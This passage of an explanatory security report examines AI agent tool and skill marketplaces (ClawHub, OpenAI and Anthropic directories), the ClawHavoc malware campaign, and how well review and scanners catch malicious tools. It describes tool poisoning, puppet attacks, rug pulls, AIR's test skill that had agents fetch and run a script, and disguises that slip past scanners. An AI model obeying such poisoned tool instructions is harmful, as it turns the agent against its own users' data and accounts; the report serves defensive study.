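Most of the campaign has no bearing on the third claim, that the tool will run with useful privileges, because a person who runs malware from the terminal gives it access to their files whether or not they have an AI agent. ClawHavoc is therefore strong evidence about who can publish, but it reveals little about how often malicious tools turn agents against their users. The three skills whose own code did the damage show that the more direct attack was also possible.

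### How ClawHub responded

The one-week rule for GitHub accounts was already in place when the attack began, but it did not prevent it. The rule may have delayed some attackers by a few days, but it put no limit on what an account could upload once it was old enough, so one account could publish 354 malicious skills.

In early February, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added the first new measure, a reporting feature. Signed-in users could report skills, with up to 20 active reports each at a time, and ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three people had reported it. Moderators could then restore the skill, delete it or ban its publisher.

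User reports work better against a few bad skills than against a mass attack. Hiding 354 skills would have taken at least 1,416 reports, or 71 users each using their full allowance, unless moderators cleared reports along the way. Banning the account was much quicker, and ClawHub did delete hightower6eu. But someone had to notice the account first, and by then people could have been downloading its skills for days.

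The clean-up was uneven. OpenSourceMalware says it contacted Steinberger and ClawHub's administrators several times before getting a reply, and that most of the skills were still in OpenClaw's GitHub repository when it last updated its report on 3 February. Antiy says the project announced that same day that it had removed the skills by hand, but Antiy found that some had only been hidden from search and that others, including the 60 from moonshine-100rze, were still available two days later. OpenClaw also brought in Jamieson O'Reilly to lead its security work. O'Reilly, a security researcher, had earlier found OpenClaw installations exposed on the internet.

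ClawHub then added automated scanning through a partnership with VirusTotal, which The Hacker News reported on 8 February, according to CertPro. As OpenClaw described the system, ClawHub packed each new skill into a single file and checked whether VirusTotal had seen it before. If not, ClawHub uploaded the file, and a language model analyzed the instructions and any scripts to determine what the skill actually did. ClawHub approved skills that the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily.

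This scanning would probably have stopped much of ClawHavoc in the form it took. VirusTotal had already run the same kind of analysis on 314 of hightower6eu's skills and judged all of them malicious. But OpenClaw called the system "not a silver bullet" and warned that a skill could use ordinary language to tell an agent to do something harmful without triggering a virus signature. The scan also ran after publication, so users could install a new skill before the result came back.

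By May, OpenClaw's documentation listed ClawScan, the project's own auditing system, alongside VirusTotal. OpenClaw had added NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner by June, and it added Tencent's A.I.G later. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found attackers still using the fake-prerequisite trick on ClawHub in May.

### The rules in late November 2026

ClawHub now checks a skill before anyone can install it, which is the most important change since February. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, as of late November 2026 ClawHub confirms that the publisher has the right to publish under the chosen account name, checks that the files are in order, and holds the new version as pending while automated security checks run. Users cannot find a pending version in searches, install it or download it. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of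 time, ClawHub does not publish the version.

According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the current audit combines SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan. It no longer includes VirusTotal. ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description and requested access match what its files do. A skill that needs a password to post on social media is acceptable if it discloses that need, but ClawScan should flag a weather skill that reads a file of keys.

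Each audit produces a risk level, which reflects how much power the skill would have, and a status such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. ClawHub can still list skills marked Review or Warn, so users must decide whether to use them. It refuses some files because its tools cannot read them. For example, it bans compiled Python files in skills until Tencent fixes a flaw that prevents A.I.G from inspecting them.

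Other rules cover the methods used in ClawHavoc. OpenClaw now prohibits disguised installation commands and commands that download and run a script without giving the user a clear way to review it. It also bans publishing large numbers of low-effort skills and manipulating download counts or other trust signals. Publishers cannot give their skills topic labels such as "official" or "verified".

OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* now also describes daily checks for signs of abuse by publishers, which the June version did not mention. A publisher who crosses a threshold can get an automatic warning, and if the signs persist past a deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without waiting for a moderator. Daily checks could still miss the start of a burst like the one on 31 January, but they should make it harder for one account to keep uploading malware for a week.

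OpenClaw still describes ClawHub as "open to publishing", and the publishing procedure does not require a person to approve a new publisher or read a new skill. The minimum age for a GitHub account may have risen from one week to two. A publishing guide that a user posted on ClawHub quotes an error message with a 14-day minimum, but the official instructions give no figure. An attacker still needs a free account and a short wait, and now also has to write a skill that gets past the scanners.

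## Platforms that review tools before listing them

Since the attack on ClawHub, the registry has required skills to pass automated checks before anyone can install them. OpenAI and Anthropic run directories with similar checks, and their staff also examine some submissions. Developers with no connection to either company can apply, so whether the first claim in the open-publishing premise holds depends on what applicants have to prove and how much of the tool anyone examines.

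### OpenAI's first two stores

OpenAI was already reviewing tools in 2023, when it ran a store for the original ChatGPT plugins. Umar Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner studied that store in *LLM Platform Security* (2023). They identified ways that plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, then examined published plugins to see whether these attacks could happen in practice. Some plugins asked users for login details to the users' own servers. Others had descriptions written to control ChatGPT's behaviour beyond the plugin's own job.

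OpenAI had approved these plugins, so the study shows that a reviewed store could contain the kind of text that tool poisoning relies on. The study did not establish that any developer meant harm, and it could not count the plugins OpenAI had rejected, so it is a poor measure of how well the review worked overall.

OpenAI retired these plugins in spring 2024 in favour of GPTs. When the GPT Store opened in January 2024, builders had to put their name or a verified website on their profile to list a GPT. OpenAI combined human and automated review and let users report GPTs. A GPT could call outside services through "actions", which work much like tools. Builders could also share a GPT by link without listing it in the store.

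OpenAI opened its current directory to outside developers on 17 December 2025, when it still called the products apps (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Alpic's *How to submit your app to the ChatGPT directory*, a guide from a company that makes tools for app developers, explains that a ChatGPT app now ships as a plugin. OpenAI has reused that old name for a different product, a package that can contain a connection to an MCP server, skills, or both. A single directory serves ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

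### Getting a plugin past OpenAI

Suppose Alice, who published a weather server in the official MCP Registry, now wants ChatGPT users to find it. She runs the server at a public web address. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the procedure:

1. Alice verifies her identity with OpenAI, either as an individual or as a business. The directory will show the verified name. She also needs to own the OpenAI account that submits the plugin, or to have the owner's permission.
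2. She uploads the package as a ZIP file, and OpenAI runs automated checks on the listing text and on any skills inside.
3. She connects her server and places a code from OpenAI at a fixed address on its domain, which proves that she controls it. OpenAI then scans the server's tools.
4. She supplies five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not, along with a video demonstration and, if the server requires a login, a test account.
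5. She accepts OpenAI's policies and submits. If OpenAI approves the plugin, she decides when to publish it.

The official registry lets Mallory list a bank's remote server under her own name. The domain check here would require her to place a file on the bank's website first.

The scan also covers text that the official registry never collects. According to *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI imports every tool's name, description and parameters into the submission, so reviewers and scanners can examine what the model will read.

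Reviewers cannot examine the server's code, because it stays on the developer's machines. They see only how the server responds to test calls. Since the developer supplies the test account, a malicious developer could program the server to behave well only for that account. Skills are easier to inspect because all their files are in the ZIP. OpenAI requires every skill to pass safety and security scans, which can take up to two hours.

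How much human review a plugin gets is unclear. OpenAI repeatedly refers to a review team but commits only to saying that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews". A plugin made up only of skills needs no test cases or video, so a reviewer has less material to assess.

### What leads OpenAI to reject a plugin

An unverified publisher name leads to rejection. OpenAI lists four other common reasons:

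- Reviewers cannot connect to the server or log in, often because the test account asks for a code from a phone.
- A test case gives the wrong result.
- The tools return personal data that the developer's privacy policy does not mention.
- The annotations that describe a tool's behaviour appear to be wrong.

The annotations indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether it can do something irreversible, and whether it reaches the open internet. The developer has to justify each value in writing, and the justification can't override the annotation. For example, a tool that sends emails can't be marked read-only.

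The first two reasons concern whether the product works. The other two relate more to security, but they mostly affect careless developers. An attacker who wrote an accurate privacy policy and honest annotations could avoid all four, but would still have to pass any other checks in the scans and human review.

### What OpenAI checks again after a change

If Alice changes her plugin's listing text or its skills, she has to upload a new package and go through review again. If she moves the server to a different domain, she has to submit a new plugin.

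Changes to tools on a published server go through a faster process. OpenAI scans each server daily and compares its tools with the approved versions. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks. If a developer rewrites the description of an existing tool, users keep the old description until the new one passes. A deleted tool becomes unavailable as soon as a scan detects the deletion.

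This is a fairly strong defence against a rug pull that changes a tool's description, if the scanner detects the harmful text. It protects much less against a change in the server's code. OpenAI keeps a copy of each tool's definition but not of the program behind it, and a developer can deploy new code or return different results without another review. So Mallory could leave an approved description unchanged and start copying the data users send.

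### Anthropic's connectors

Anthropic has made it easier to get into its directory of connectors, its name for MCP servers that users link to Claude. In an early FAQ, it asked developers to fill in an interest form and warned that meeting the standards did not guarantee a place. Now anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a remote server, except that on Team and Enterprise plans an owner of the company's account must do it.

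On the submission form, developers give the server's address, listing text, company details, and information about who owns the service behind the tools. They must also confirm that they have run every tool and accept seven policies, including one on prompt injection. Anthropic doesn't require proof that the applicant controls the server's domain, and notes that only the open MCP Registry does. Anthropic's rules require developers to own the services they connect to or have permission to use them, but at submission Anthropic largely takes the developer's word for this.

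When a developer submits a server, Anthropic automatically scans it for policy compliance and, by default, lists it as a Community connector. A person reviews only some submissions. If Anthropic's automated assessment flags a listing as especially useful to Claude users, Anthropic may escalate it to Verified review, in which reviewers test each tool. Developers cannot apply for Verified review. Anthropic asks for test access only at that stage, so a Community connector that requires a login may be listed without a reviewer ever logging in.

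Anthropic tells users the limits of both labels. Before a user adds a Community connector, Claude shows a reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth. Anthropic's *Connector verification* page describes the Verified label as a test of quality and compatibility, and says it "isn't a security audit". An older version of the page said that Anthropic had reviewed Verified connectors for "quality and security". The newer wording is weaker, and probably gives users a more accurate idea of what a short functional test can establish.

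The first claim in the open-publishing premise largely holds for Community connectors, since a stranger needs only a paid subscription and a server that passes an automated scan. A listing also supports the second claim, that users will find the tool, because Claude can recommend any entry in Anthropic's directory during a conversation. OpenAI, by contrast, chooses a few plugins to promote, and most of the plugins it publishes appear only when someone searches for them by name or follows a direct link.

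### What Anthropic forbids

Several of Anthropic's grounds for rejecting a tool directly address tool poisoning. A tool's description must not contain hidden or encoded instructions, tell Claude to call other software the user did not request, interfere with Claude's use of other tools, or direct it to fetch instructions from elsewhere. OpenAI's four common reasons for rejection include nothing comparable, though its wider policies may.

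Anthropic also rejects a tool that can both read and change data through a general-purpose request. Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user each time, but it always asks before running one marked as destructive. A tool that did both could not be labeled accurately. The system still depends on honest labels. If Mallory marked a tool that secretly deleted files as read-only, the user might never see a prompt. A reviewer would test the tool by hand only if her connector went to Verified review.

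Anthropic's (2026) directory policy of 15 April bars listed software from transferring money or cryptocurrency, serving advertising, or extracting data from Claude's memory or a user's chat history. It also excludes software that exists mainly to generate images, video or audio. The ban on financial transfers limits what a listed tool can do with its own privileges.

After a connector is published, its developer can change its tools without resubmitting anything. Anthropic tells developers to deploy the change to their server, so a new tool can reach the model without anyone at Anthropic having approved it. A human reviewer must still approve edits to the public listing, including its description and icon.

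Anthropic promises ongoing reviews of listed software in its policy but sets no timetable. An older version of its instructions, *Manage your listing after publishing*, said that servers had "no scheduled re-review". The current version omits that phrase, which may or may not mean the practice has changed.

### Anthropic's plugins and skills

To list a skill in Anthropic's directory, a developer has to put it in a plugin, which may also contain a local MCP server. Anthropic no longer accepts new local servers as separate listings.

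Anthropic's procedure for plugins is stricter than its procedure for connectors. The publisher keeps the plugin in a GitHub repository, and Anthropic checks that the publisher's GitHub account can write to it. This stops people from submitting someone else's repository as their own, though they can still copy the code into a new one. The repository must be public before the plugin goes live.

Anthropic then validates the files and runs a security scan. Some findings hold a version back until a reviewer has read it. Others cause the version to fail, and the developer may learn the general category of the problem, such as sending data to an undisclosed destination. By default, a version that passes every check still goes live only when a reviewer publishes it. Anthropic can allow later versions of a particular plugin to go live automatically after passing.

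An update gets the same validation and security scan as the first submission, and users keep the last published version while the new one waits. If an update fails the scan, later versions also wait until a reviewer clears the plugin, so an attacker can't keep submitting small variations until one passes. Anthropic also limits each organisation to 10 submissions in 24 hours, which would have slowed the account that published 354 malicious skills on ClawHub.

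Developers can appeal, but only once for each decision. They have to appeal a rejected submission before editing or resubmitting it.

These checks don't guarantee a thorough review. In an FAQ on its plugin page, Anthropic describes its checks on community plugins as "basic automated review" and says there are limits to what it can review. The fuller instructions say a reviewer normally publishes each version, which suggests more human involvement, but the reviewer may take only a quick look at a version that has passed a scan.

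### GitHub, Docker and Microsoft

Some companies that publish curated MCP catalogues do not make the agent most of their users run. These companies differ in how they accept outside contributions.

GitHub opened its MCP Registry in September 2025 with a selection of servers, many from well-known companies. It takes outside submissions through the official registry and relies on that registry's namespace check for proof of identity.

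Developers submit tools to Docker through a public GitHub repository, and Docker's staff review each submission. A developer can supply a finished Docker image or let Docker build one from the source code. If Docker builds the image, it also signs it, so users can tell that the image came from Docker and hasn't been altered since. The signature stops an attacker from swapping in a different program between review and installation, but it doesn't make the original source code safe.

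In May 2025 Microsoft announced that servers in its Windows registry would need signed code, a declared set of privileges and security testing, and would not be allowed to change their tool definitions while running. By the preview that November, the registry was a list, kept on each computer, of the servers available on it. Outside developers could therefore get their servers listed by persuading someone to install their software, without first being accepted into a public catalogue.

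### How the catalogues compare

The table compares these catalogues with the two open ones from earlier sections. A dash means the point is not established. The GPT Store entry describes the store's rules at launch, and the Windows entry describes Microsoft's announced requirements.

| Catalogue | Identity proof | Human review before listing | Automated scan | Re-review of updates | Takedown route |
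|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI plugins | Verified person or business; control of the server's domain | Review team; depth uncertain | Yes | Full review for new packages; daily scan of tool definitions; none for server code | User reports; OpenAI can remove without notice |
| GPT Store (2024) | Name or verified website | Yes, for some or all | Yes | — | User reports |
| Anthropic connectors | Paid account; no domain proof | Some submissions | Yes | Reviewer approves listing edits; tool changes need no resubmission | Report to Anthropic |
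| Anthropic plugins | Paid account; write access to the GitHub repository | Reviewer publishes each version by default | Yes | Scan of every version | Report to Anthropic |
| GitHub MCP Registry | Account or domain, through the official registry | GitHub selected the first entries | — | — | Through GitHub |
| Docker catalogue | GitHub account | Yes | Yes | — | Through Docker |
| Windows registry (2025) | Signed code | — | Security testing | No changes to tool definitions while running | Microsoft can revoke a signature |
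| Official MCP Registry | GitHub account or domain | No | No scan of behaviour | Name checks only | Abuse report; maintainers mark the entry deleted |
| ClawHub | GitHub account | No | Yes | Scan of every version | User reports; moderators can ban publishers |

Open and reviewed catalogues are more alike than one would expect from their labels. ClawHub, an open catalogue, now scans every version of a skill, while Anthropic, which reviews connectors before listing them, lets a listed connector's tools change without resubmission. Identity checks also vary, and OpenAI asks publishers for far more than any of the other platforms do.

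### Ways around the directory

Users of ChatGPT and Claude can also connect tools that nobody has reviewed. The simplest way to do this in Claude is with a custom connector. A user pastes in a server's web address, signs in if necessary, and can then use its tools. Users on the free plan can add one custom connector. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to add the server for the organisation first.

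Mallory can make this easier for her victims because Anthropic lets any developer create a link that opens the form with the server's name and address already filled in. Claude shows a warning that the values came from an external link, and the user still has to confirm. But the attackers on ClawHub persuaded people to paste unfamiliar commands into a terminal, and clicking a link and confirming is a smaller request.

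ChatGPT's equivalent is called developer mode. According to the instructions that the company Archive gives customers for connecting its server, Plus and Pro users turn the mode on in their settings and then add the connector. In a company workspace, someone adds the connector for everyone, and each member then enables it. Whoever adds it has to tick a box that reads "I understand and want to continue", which ChatGPT shows for every MCP server that OpenAI has not reviewed.

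Claude Desktop users can also install a local server by dragging a file into the settings page, although Anthropic has stopped accepting such files for its directory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users add a whole plugin marketplace by giving its address, and anyone with a Git repository can create one. OpenAI applies a lower standard to plugins that a company installs in its own workspace than to public ones.

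Platforms sometimes direct riskier software to an unreviewed route. OpenAI does not accept plugins with lifecycle hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work, and suggests that developers who need them have users install the plugin by hand. Anthropic similarly lets a company list a connector with safe settings and give business customers a separate address for a version with more powerful permissions. Both policies are reasonable, since a public directory should be cautious and business customers may know the developer well, but the version that can do more harm goes unreviewed.

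Once connected, a custom connector runs on the same infrastructure as a listed one, and its tools are just as capable even though nobody reviewed them. The main difference is how users find it. Claude never recommends custom connectors, and publishing a server in the official MCP Registry does not make it appear in Claude. An attacker who avoids the directory therefore has to reach each victim another way, such as a forum post, a tutorial or a convincing email. This weakens the second claim in the open-publishing premise, but the third can still hold in full.

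### The case for review, and the cost

Anthropic presents its directory as a way for users to find good software that meets its standards for safety, security and compatibility. An older Anthropic guide promised developers credibility and a one-click connection. Alpic argues that a reviewed plugin gives users an alternative to pasting in an address themselves.

The better security argument for a directory is that its operator can see who submitted a tool, refuse descriptions written to manipulate the model, and remove a bad listing without waiting for npm or a domain registrar to act. OpenAI's identity check adds a deterrent, because an attacker with a verified name has more to lose than one with a free GitHub account. Stolen identities and shell companies would weaken that deterrent.

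These benefits come with delays and paperwork for honest developers. Kushnir (2026), in *How to get an MCP server into the Claude directory*, describes building a travel connector alone in four days, submitting it on 10 July and waiting until 30 July for approval. One developer's experience may not be typical, especially since Anthropic's instructions now describe automatic listing as the default. OpenAI does not estimate how long a review will take and refuses requests to speed one up. It also allows only one active review per plugin, and Alpic warns that a single mistake can therefore delay approval by a full review cycle.

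These delays probably deter honest developers more than determined attackers. A hobbyist may give up after three weeks, while a criminal group can work on something else as it waits. Delay can also keep users exposed to a known flaw. If a developer finds a dangerous mistake in a skill published through OpenAI, they must either leave the faulty version available or take the plugin down until OpenAI reviews and approves the corrected one.

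The other drawback of review is the power it gives a platform. OpenAI reserves the right to remove any plugin at any time, for any reason and without notice. It decides which plugins to promote and doesn't accept requests for promotion. It supports servers with a different address for each customer only from developers it already has a relationship with. Anthropic makes rare exceptions to its standard terms for strategic partners, and it initiates those partnerships itself. A small developer who competes with a partner, or with the platform's own product, has little protection beyond an appeal to the company that made the decision.

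Some rules reflect product choices as well as safety. Anthropic's ban on advertising protects users from manipulation, but it also rules out a common way to fund free software. Its ban on financial transfers keeps wallet tools out of the directory, but users can still add one as a custom connector. A listed connector could then target the wallet tool with a puppet attack.

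## How well review and automated scanning catch bad tools

The evidence so far suggests that current checks on tools stop crude attacks but miss many careful ones. Some researchers have submitted a tool whose purpose they know to see whether a catalogue accepts it. Others run several scanners on the same tools and compare the results.

### A server that declared itself malicious

In 2025 Song and colleagues submitted a test MCP server to three popular catalogues, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. Its only tool appeared to report the weather, but when an agent called it, the tool ran a second, harmless function that stood in for an attack. In the README, the page that introduces a project on GitHub, the researchers stated that the server simulated malicious behaviour and explained how it worked.

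MCP.so, Smithery and Glama all accepted the server without a warning. Submissions mainly required a name and the address of the GitHub project, since none of the sites stores the code. MCP.so displayed no security labels at the time, while Smithery labelled servers "scanned" once its automated tools had inspected them. Glama gave every server a security label, which for this one was "safe to use".

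The code contained no harmful action, so a scanner that checked only for signs of theft would correctly have found nothing. But no person or program at the three sites acted on a plain statement of malicious purpose. Real attackers don't publish such statements, so the test can't measure how often the sites would miss a disguised attack.

One server on three sites is also a very small sample. Even if each site independently caught half of all such servers, all three would still accept about one in eight. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test, so it is unknown whether the sites have become stricter since.

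### What users and models notice

Song and colleagues tested whether users could spot malicious servers listed in a catalogue. Their 20 participants were mostly developers, researchers or students in software and AI. They built an imitation catalogue of 13 servers, four of them malicious, though the paper's introduction implies a total of twelve. Each malicious server used a different method: tool poisoning, a puppet attack, a rug pull, or harmful instructions hidden in an outside source that the tool consults.

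Participants first chose servers for a travel-planning agent, without knowing that any were malicious. Each picked about three of the 13 servers, and 15 of the 20 participants picked at least one malicious server. Three servers chosen at random would include a malicious one about 71% of the time, so the participants did no better than chance.

The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. One person found all four, and eight found none. On average, participants found 1.15, slightly fewer than the 1.23 expected from naming four servers at random. This comparison is rough because some participants may have named fewer than four.

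The six participants with a security role did better, finding 2.2 malicious servers on average, compared with 0.7 for everyone else. But they still missed nearly half, and one found none. Most participants had read the source code, which ordinary users are unlikely to do. On the other hand, the participants knew the catalogue was a simulation and may have taken less care than they would with their own data.

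In interviews, 80% of the 20 participants wanted platforms to act as gatekeepers. At least 14 said that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's assurances made them less wary, which suggests that a mistaken "safe" label could be worse than no label. Nine had stopped reading permission requests closely after the first few uses, and five habitually let the agent run tools without asking.

The model might also refuse to follow a malicious tool. Song and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on five models from 2024 and 2025. Attacks through outside sources succeeded 81% of the time, tool poisoning 64% and puppet attacks 52%. In one tool-poisoning attack, the description of a price-checking tool led the model to report a cryptocurrency's price as 10% lower than it was.

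Results varied greatly between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 92% of the attacks and Meta's LLaMA3.1-70B only 29%, mainly because LLaMA was worse at using tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused every puppet attack, but nearly half of the tool-poisoning attempts against it succeeded. Newer models have replaced all five, so these rates are a poor guide to how current agents would behave. But they show that a catalogue could not rely on the models of the time to catch malicious tools that its own checks had missed.

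### The AIR test

Unlike Song and colleagues, the security company AIR let a test skill reach real users in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the skill, called brand-landingpage, offered to design a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR proposed adding it to a collection of 156 skills on GitHub. The collection had about 36,000 stars, which are bookmarks from users. The proposal was accepted after a few days, and the skill inherited the collection's star count. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

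The skill passed scans by Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners and by those that the skills.sh directory uses. The skill's files contained no harmful code, but they sent the agent to a web page that AIR controlled, which the scanners did not examine. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that agents would download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. By AIR's count, it ran on about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

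The headline *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) is overstated, because AIR tried only some of the available scanners.

Outsiders can verify part of this account, namely that the skill got into the collection and what it contained. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the proposal, its review and the skill file on GitHub. The file was still online on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

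The figure of 26,000 depends on messages that only AIR received, and some people may have run the skill on more than one agent. AIR also has a reason to prefer a large number, because it sells businesses access to a marketplace of add-ons that it has vetted itself. *Partnering with Air*, a post by Sequoia Capital, one of AIR's investors, nevertheless presents "more than 26,000 agents" as a finding of the research.

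Human reviewers would have struggled with this skill too. Hoppe points out that an honest skill for new software might well tell the agent to read the documentation and install whatever is missing, as this one did. Only the web address was wrong, and he argues that anyone who didn't already know where Google hosts Stitch had no chance of noticing. That seems too pessimistic, since a reviewer could have looked up the correct address in a minute or two, but they would have needed a reason to check.

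Scanners can sometimes detect this kind of mismatch. Socket's *stitch* (2026), displayed on skills.sh, is an automated audit of another skill for the same Google tool. Socket's scanner flagged the skill because it is presented as using official Google software but installs a package whose name does not match. The scanner gave this finding 84% confidence and classified it as a risk rather than confirmed malware. The audit dates from April, two months before AIR published its test.

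Amazon had similar problems with Alexa, its voice assistant, which also runs skills from outside developers. Lentzsch and colleagues studied 90,194 Alexa skills and found weak vetting, arbitrary skill names and incomplete disclosure of permissions, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Developers could also change the program behind a skill after approval, much as AIR changed its web page.

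### Four kinds of scanner

Scanners for tools and skills work in four main ways, and many products combine several of them.

**Pattern rules**, also called static analysis, search files for known warning signs, such as a command that downloads and runs a program or a password written into the code. They are fast and can point a reviewer to the exact line. But they reveal little about why the code does something, so a rule that detects access to a password will flag a skill that needs the password to do its job as readily as one that steals it.

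Virus engines compare files with known malware and check web addresses against lists of suspicious ones. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 engines and reputation services. Virus engines are better at catching reused malware than harmful instructions in plain English.

A language model can review a tool by reading its instructions and comparing what the tool claims to do with what it would do, as ClawHub's ClawScan does. But the model can mistake a manipulative description for an ordinary one. In the study by Song and colleagues, three participants used language models to examine the servers' code. The models found suspicious functions in two of the malicious servers, but one participant reported that the models missed the puppet attack because its instructions looked like a normal tool description.

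**Sandboxed execution** runs the tool in an isolated environment and records what happens. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes one such system, SkillDetonate, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. SkillDetonate has an agent carry out the skill and marks any sensitive data the agent reads. It follows the marker through files, programs, network connections and the agent's text, so it can detect theft even if the skill encodes the data first.

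SkillDetonate takes about two and a half minutes per skill, several times as long as a scan with pattern rules. It also detects only what the agent does during the test, so it misses a harmful instruction if the agent skips it. An attacker can exploit this by writing a skill that steers the agent away from the harmful part during testing.

### How far ClawHub's scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skills, the latest public versions on ClawHub as of 31 May 2026. The scanners were VirusTotal, a set of pattern rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which combines rules with a language model. ClawScan then based a final verdict on the three results and other information, such as who had published the skill. It judged 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious.

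| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share of the 206 "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Pattern rules | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 6.8% |
| At least one of the three | 52.8% | 75.7% |
| All three | 0.7% | at most 6.8% |

The scanners rarely flagged the same skills. The pattern rules and SkillSpector agreed most, yet both flagged only 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. Some agreement would occur by chance, so Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. No pair of scanners scored above 0.082. Of the skills with at least one flag, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner.

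The disagreement is partly by design, because SkillSpector looks mainly for risky powers rather than malware. It gave a score of 100 to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to their computer, while ClawScan judged the same skill clean because it openly disclosed what it did. ClawHub's *Stitch Design Agent* page contains similar findings, including a warning that general requests to design an interface might trigger the skill by accident. Users may want to know that, but it is not evidence of an attack.

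SkillSpector's warnings vary in how well they separate clean skills from suspicious ones. It flagged possible data exfiltration, meaning that data leaves the user's control, in 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones. These rates are close because legitimate skills, such as email summarisers, also have to send data somewhere. Dangerous code execution was a more informative warning, appearing in 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

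The final verdicts are not a reliable standard for judging the scanners. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them, and nobody has published human judgements to compare them with. Since SkillSpector also relies partly on a language model, it could share some of ClawScan's mistakes. VirusTotal's high share of the malicious skills may partly reflect the weight ClawScan gave its results. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they are studying their own employers' systems. They acknowledge these problems and describe human review of the disputed cases as the natural next step.

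Even a "malicious" verdict from ClawScan does not always mean that a skill harms the person installing it. ClawScan gave that verdict to a browser skill that openly promoted ways around the tests websites use to block bots. It rated a skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, as suspicious because the skill did not fully disclose some of the ways it could receive commands.

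The results also show why combining scanners is difficult. If ClawHub had blocked every skill that any of the three scanners flagged, it would have stopped about three quarters of the 206 skills it judged malicious, but it would also have blocked more than half the marketplace. If it had blocked only the skills that all three flagged, it would have blocked just 468, but at least 192 of the 206 would have stayed up.

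Fifty of those 206 skills had no scanner flags. ClawScan based its verdicts on their origin, their metadata and ClawHub's moderation records. A registry may therefore be able to catch some attackers by looking at who is publishing and how, even when no scanner flags their files.

### Scanners against attackers who adapt

These results come from skills as their publishers wrote them, but an attacker who knows about the scanners can revise a skill until it passes. Three weeks before the AIR report, the security company Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's malicious-skill detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh, according to The Hacker News. The company concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while the attacker can keep changing it.

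The Hong Kong researchers measured the effect on a larger scale by disguising 1,613 real malicious skills from a marketplace archive without changing what they did. Help Net Security reports that one disguise got past every scanner tested more than 90% of the time. With another, the best scanner based on pattern rules caught roughly 10% of the skills, down from about 99%. The disguised skills still worked when agents ran them.

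The starting figure of 99% probably overstates how well the scanners catch malicious skills. The researchers needed a detection to remove, so they included only skills that at least one detector had already flagged and left out any malicious skills that every detector had missed.

SkillDetonate held up much better, catching 97% of attacks in an artificial benchmark and wrongly flagging about 2% of harmless skills. It caught 87% of real malicious skills, and disguising them made little difference. But the same team created SkillDetonate and the disguises, and attackers have had little time to look for its weaknesses.

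A scanner that misses only 3% of attacks is still vulnerable to repeated attempts. If each new version of a malicious skill had an independent 3% chance of passing, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting one through within 23 tries. In practice the chances are not independent, and an attacker who learns why one version failed should need fewer tries. A registry can limit submissions, but it can't limit how often an attacker tests new versions on a private copy of the scanner.

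SiliconANGLE reports that Bogomil Balkansky of Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, described the problem AIR is addressing as "not a scanning problem" but one of checking components again as they change. Repeated checks would help only if they covered the material that contained the harmful instructions. Daily scans of the files in AIR's own test skill would have found nothing, because its harmful instructions were on a web page.

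### Why most alarms can be false

A moderator needs to know both a scanner's accuracy and the share of listings that are malicious to judge how seriously to take an alarm.

Suppose a registry has 10,000 listings, of which 1% are malicious, and runs a scanner with SkillDetonate's benchmark results.

1. Of the 100 malicious listings, the scanner flags 97 and misses 3.
2. Of the 9,900 harmless listings, it wrongly flags 2%, or 198.
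3. It therefore raises 295 alarms, of which 97 are correct. That is 33%.

Two out of three alarms are false, even though the scanner is right about 98% of the listings. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because there are 99 times as many harmless listings as malicious ones. In general, if p is the share of listings that are malicious, d the share of malicious listings that the scanner catches and f the share of harmless listings that it wrongly flags, then:

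share of alarms that are correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table applies this formula to the same scanner, with different shares of malicious listings among 10,000.

| Malicious share | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 29 | 199 | 13% |
| 1% | 97 | 198 | 33% |
| 1.9% | 184 | 196 | 48% |
| 12% | 1,164 | 176 | 87% |

All of these shares except 1% come from real marketplaces. The lowest is the share of ClawHub skills with a malicious verdict in May 2026. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) confirmed malicious payloads in 76 of 3,984 skills, or 1.9%. The highest is the share that Koi found on ClawHub on 1 February, during the ClawHavoc attack. Most of the same scanner's alarms would have been correct that day but false a few months later. Moderators may therefore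 have good reason to act on alarms immediately during an attack and more cautiously at other times.

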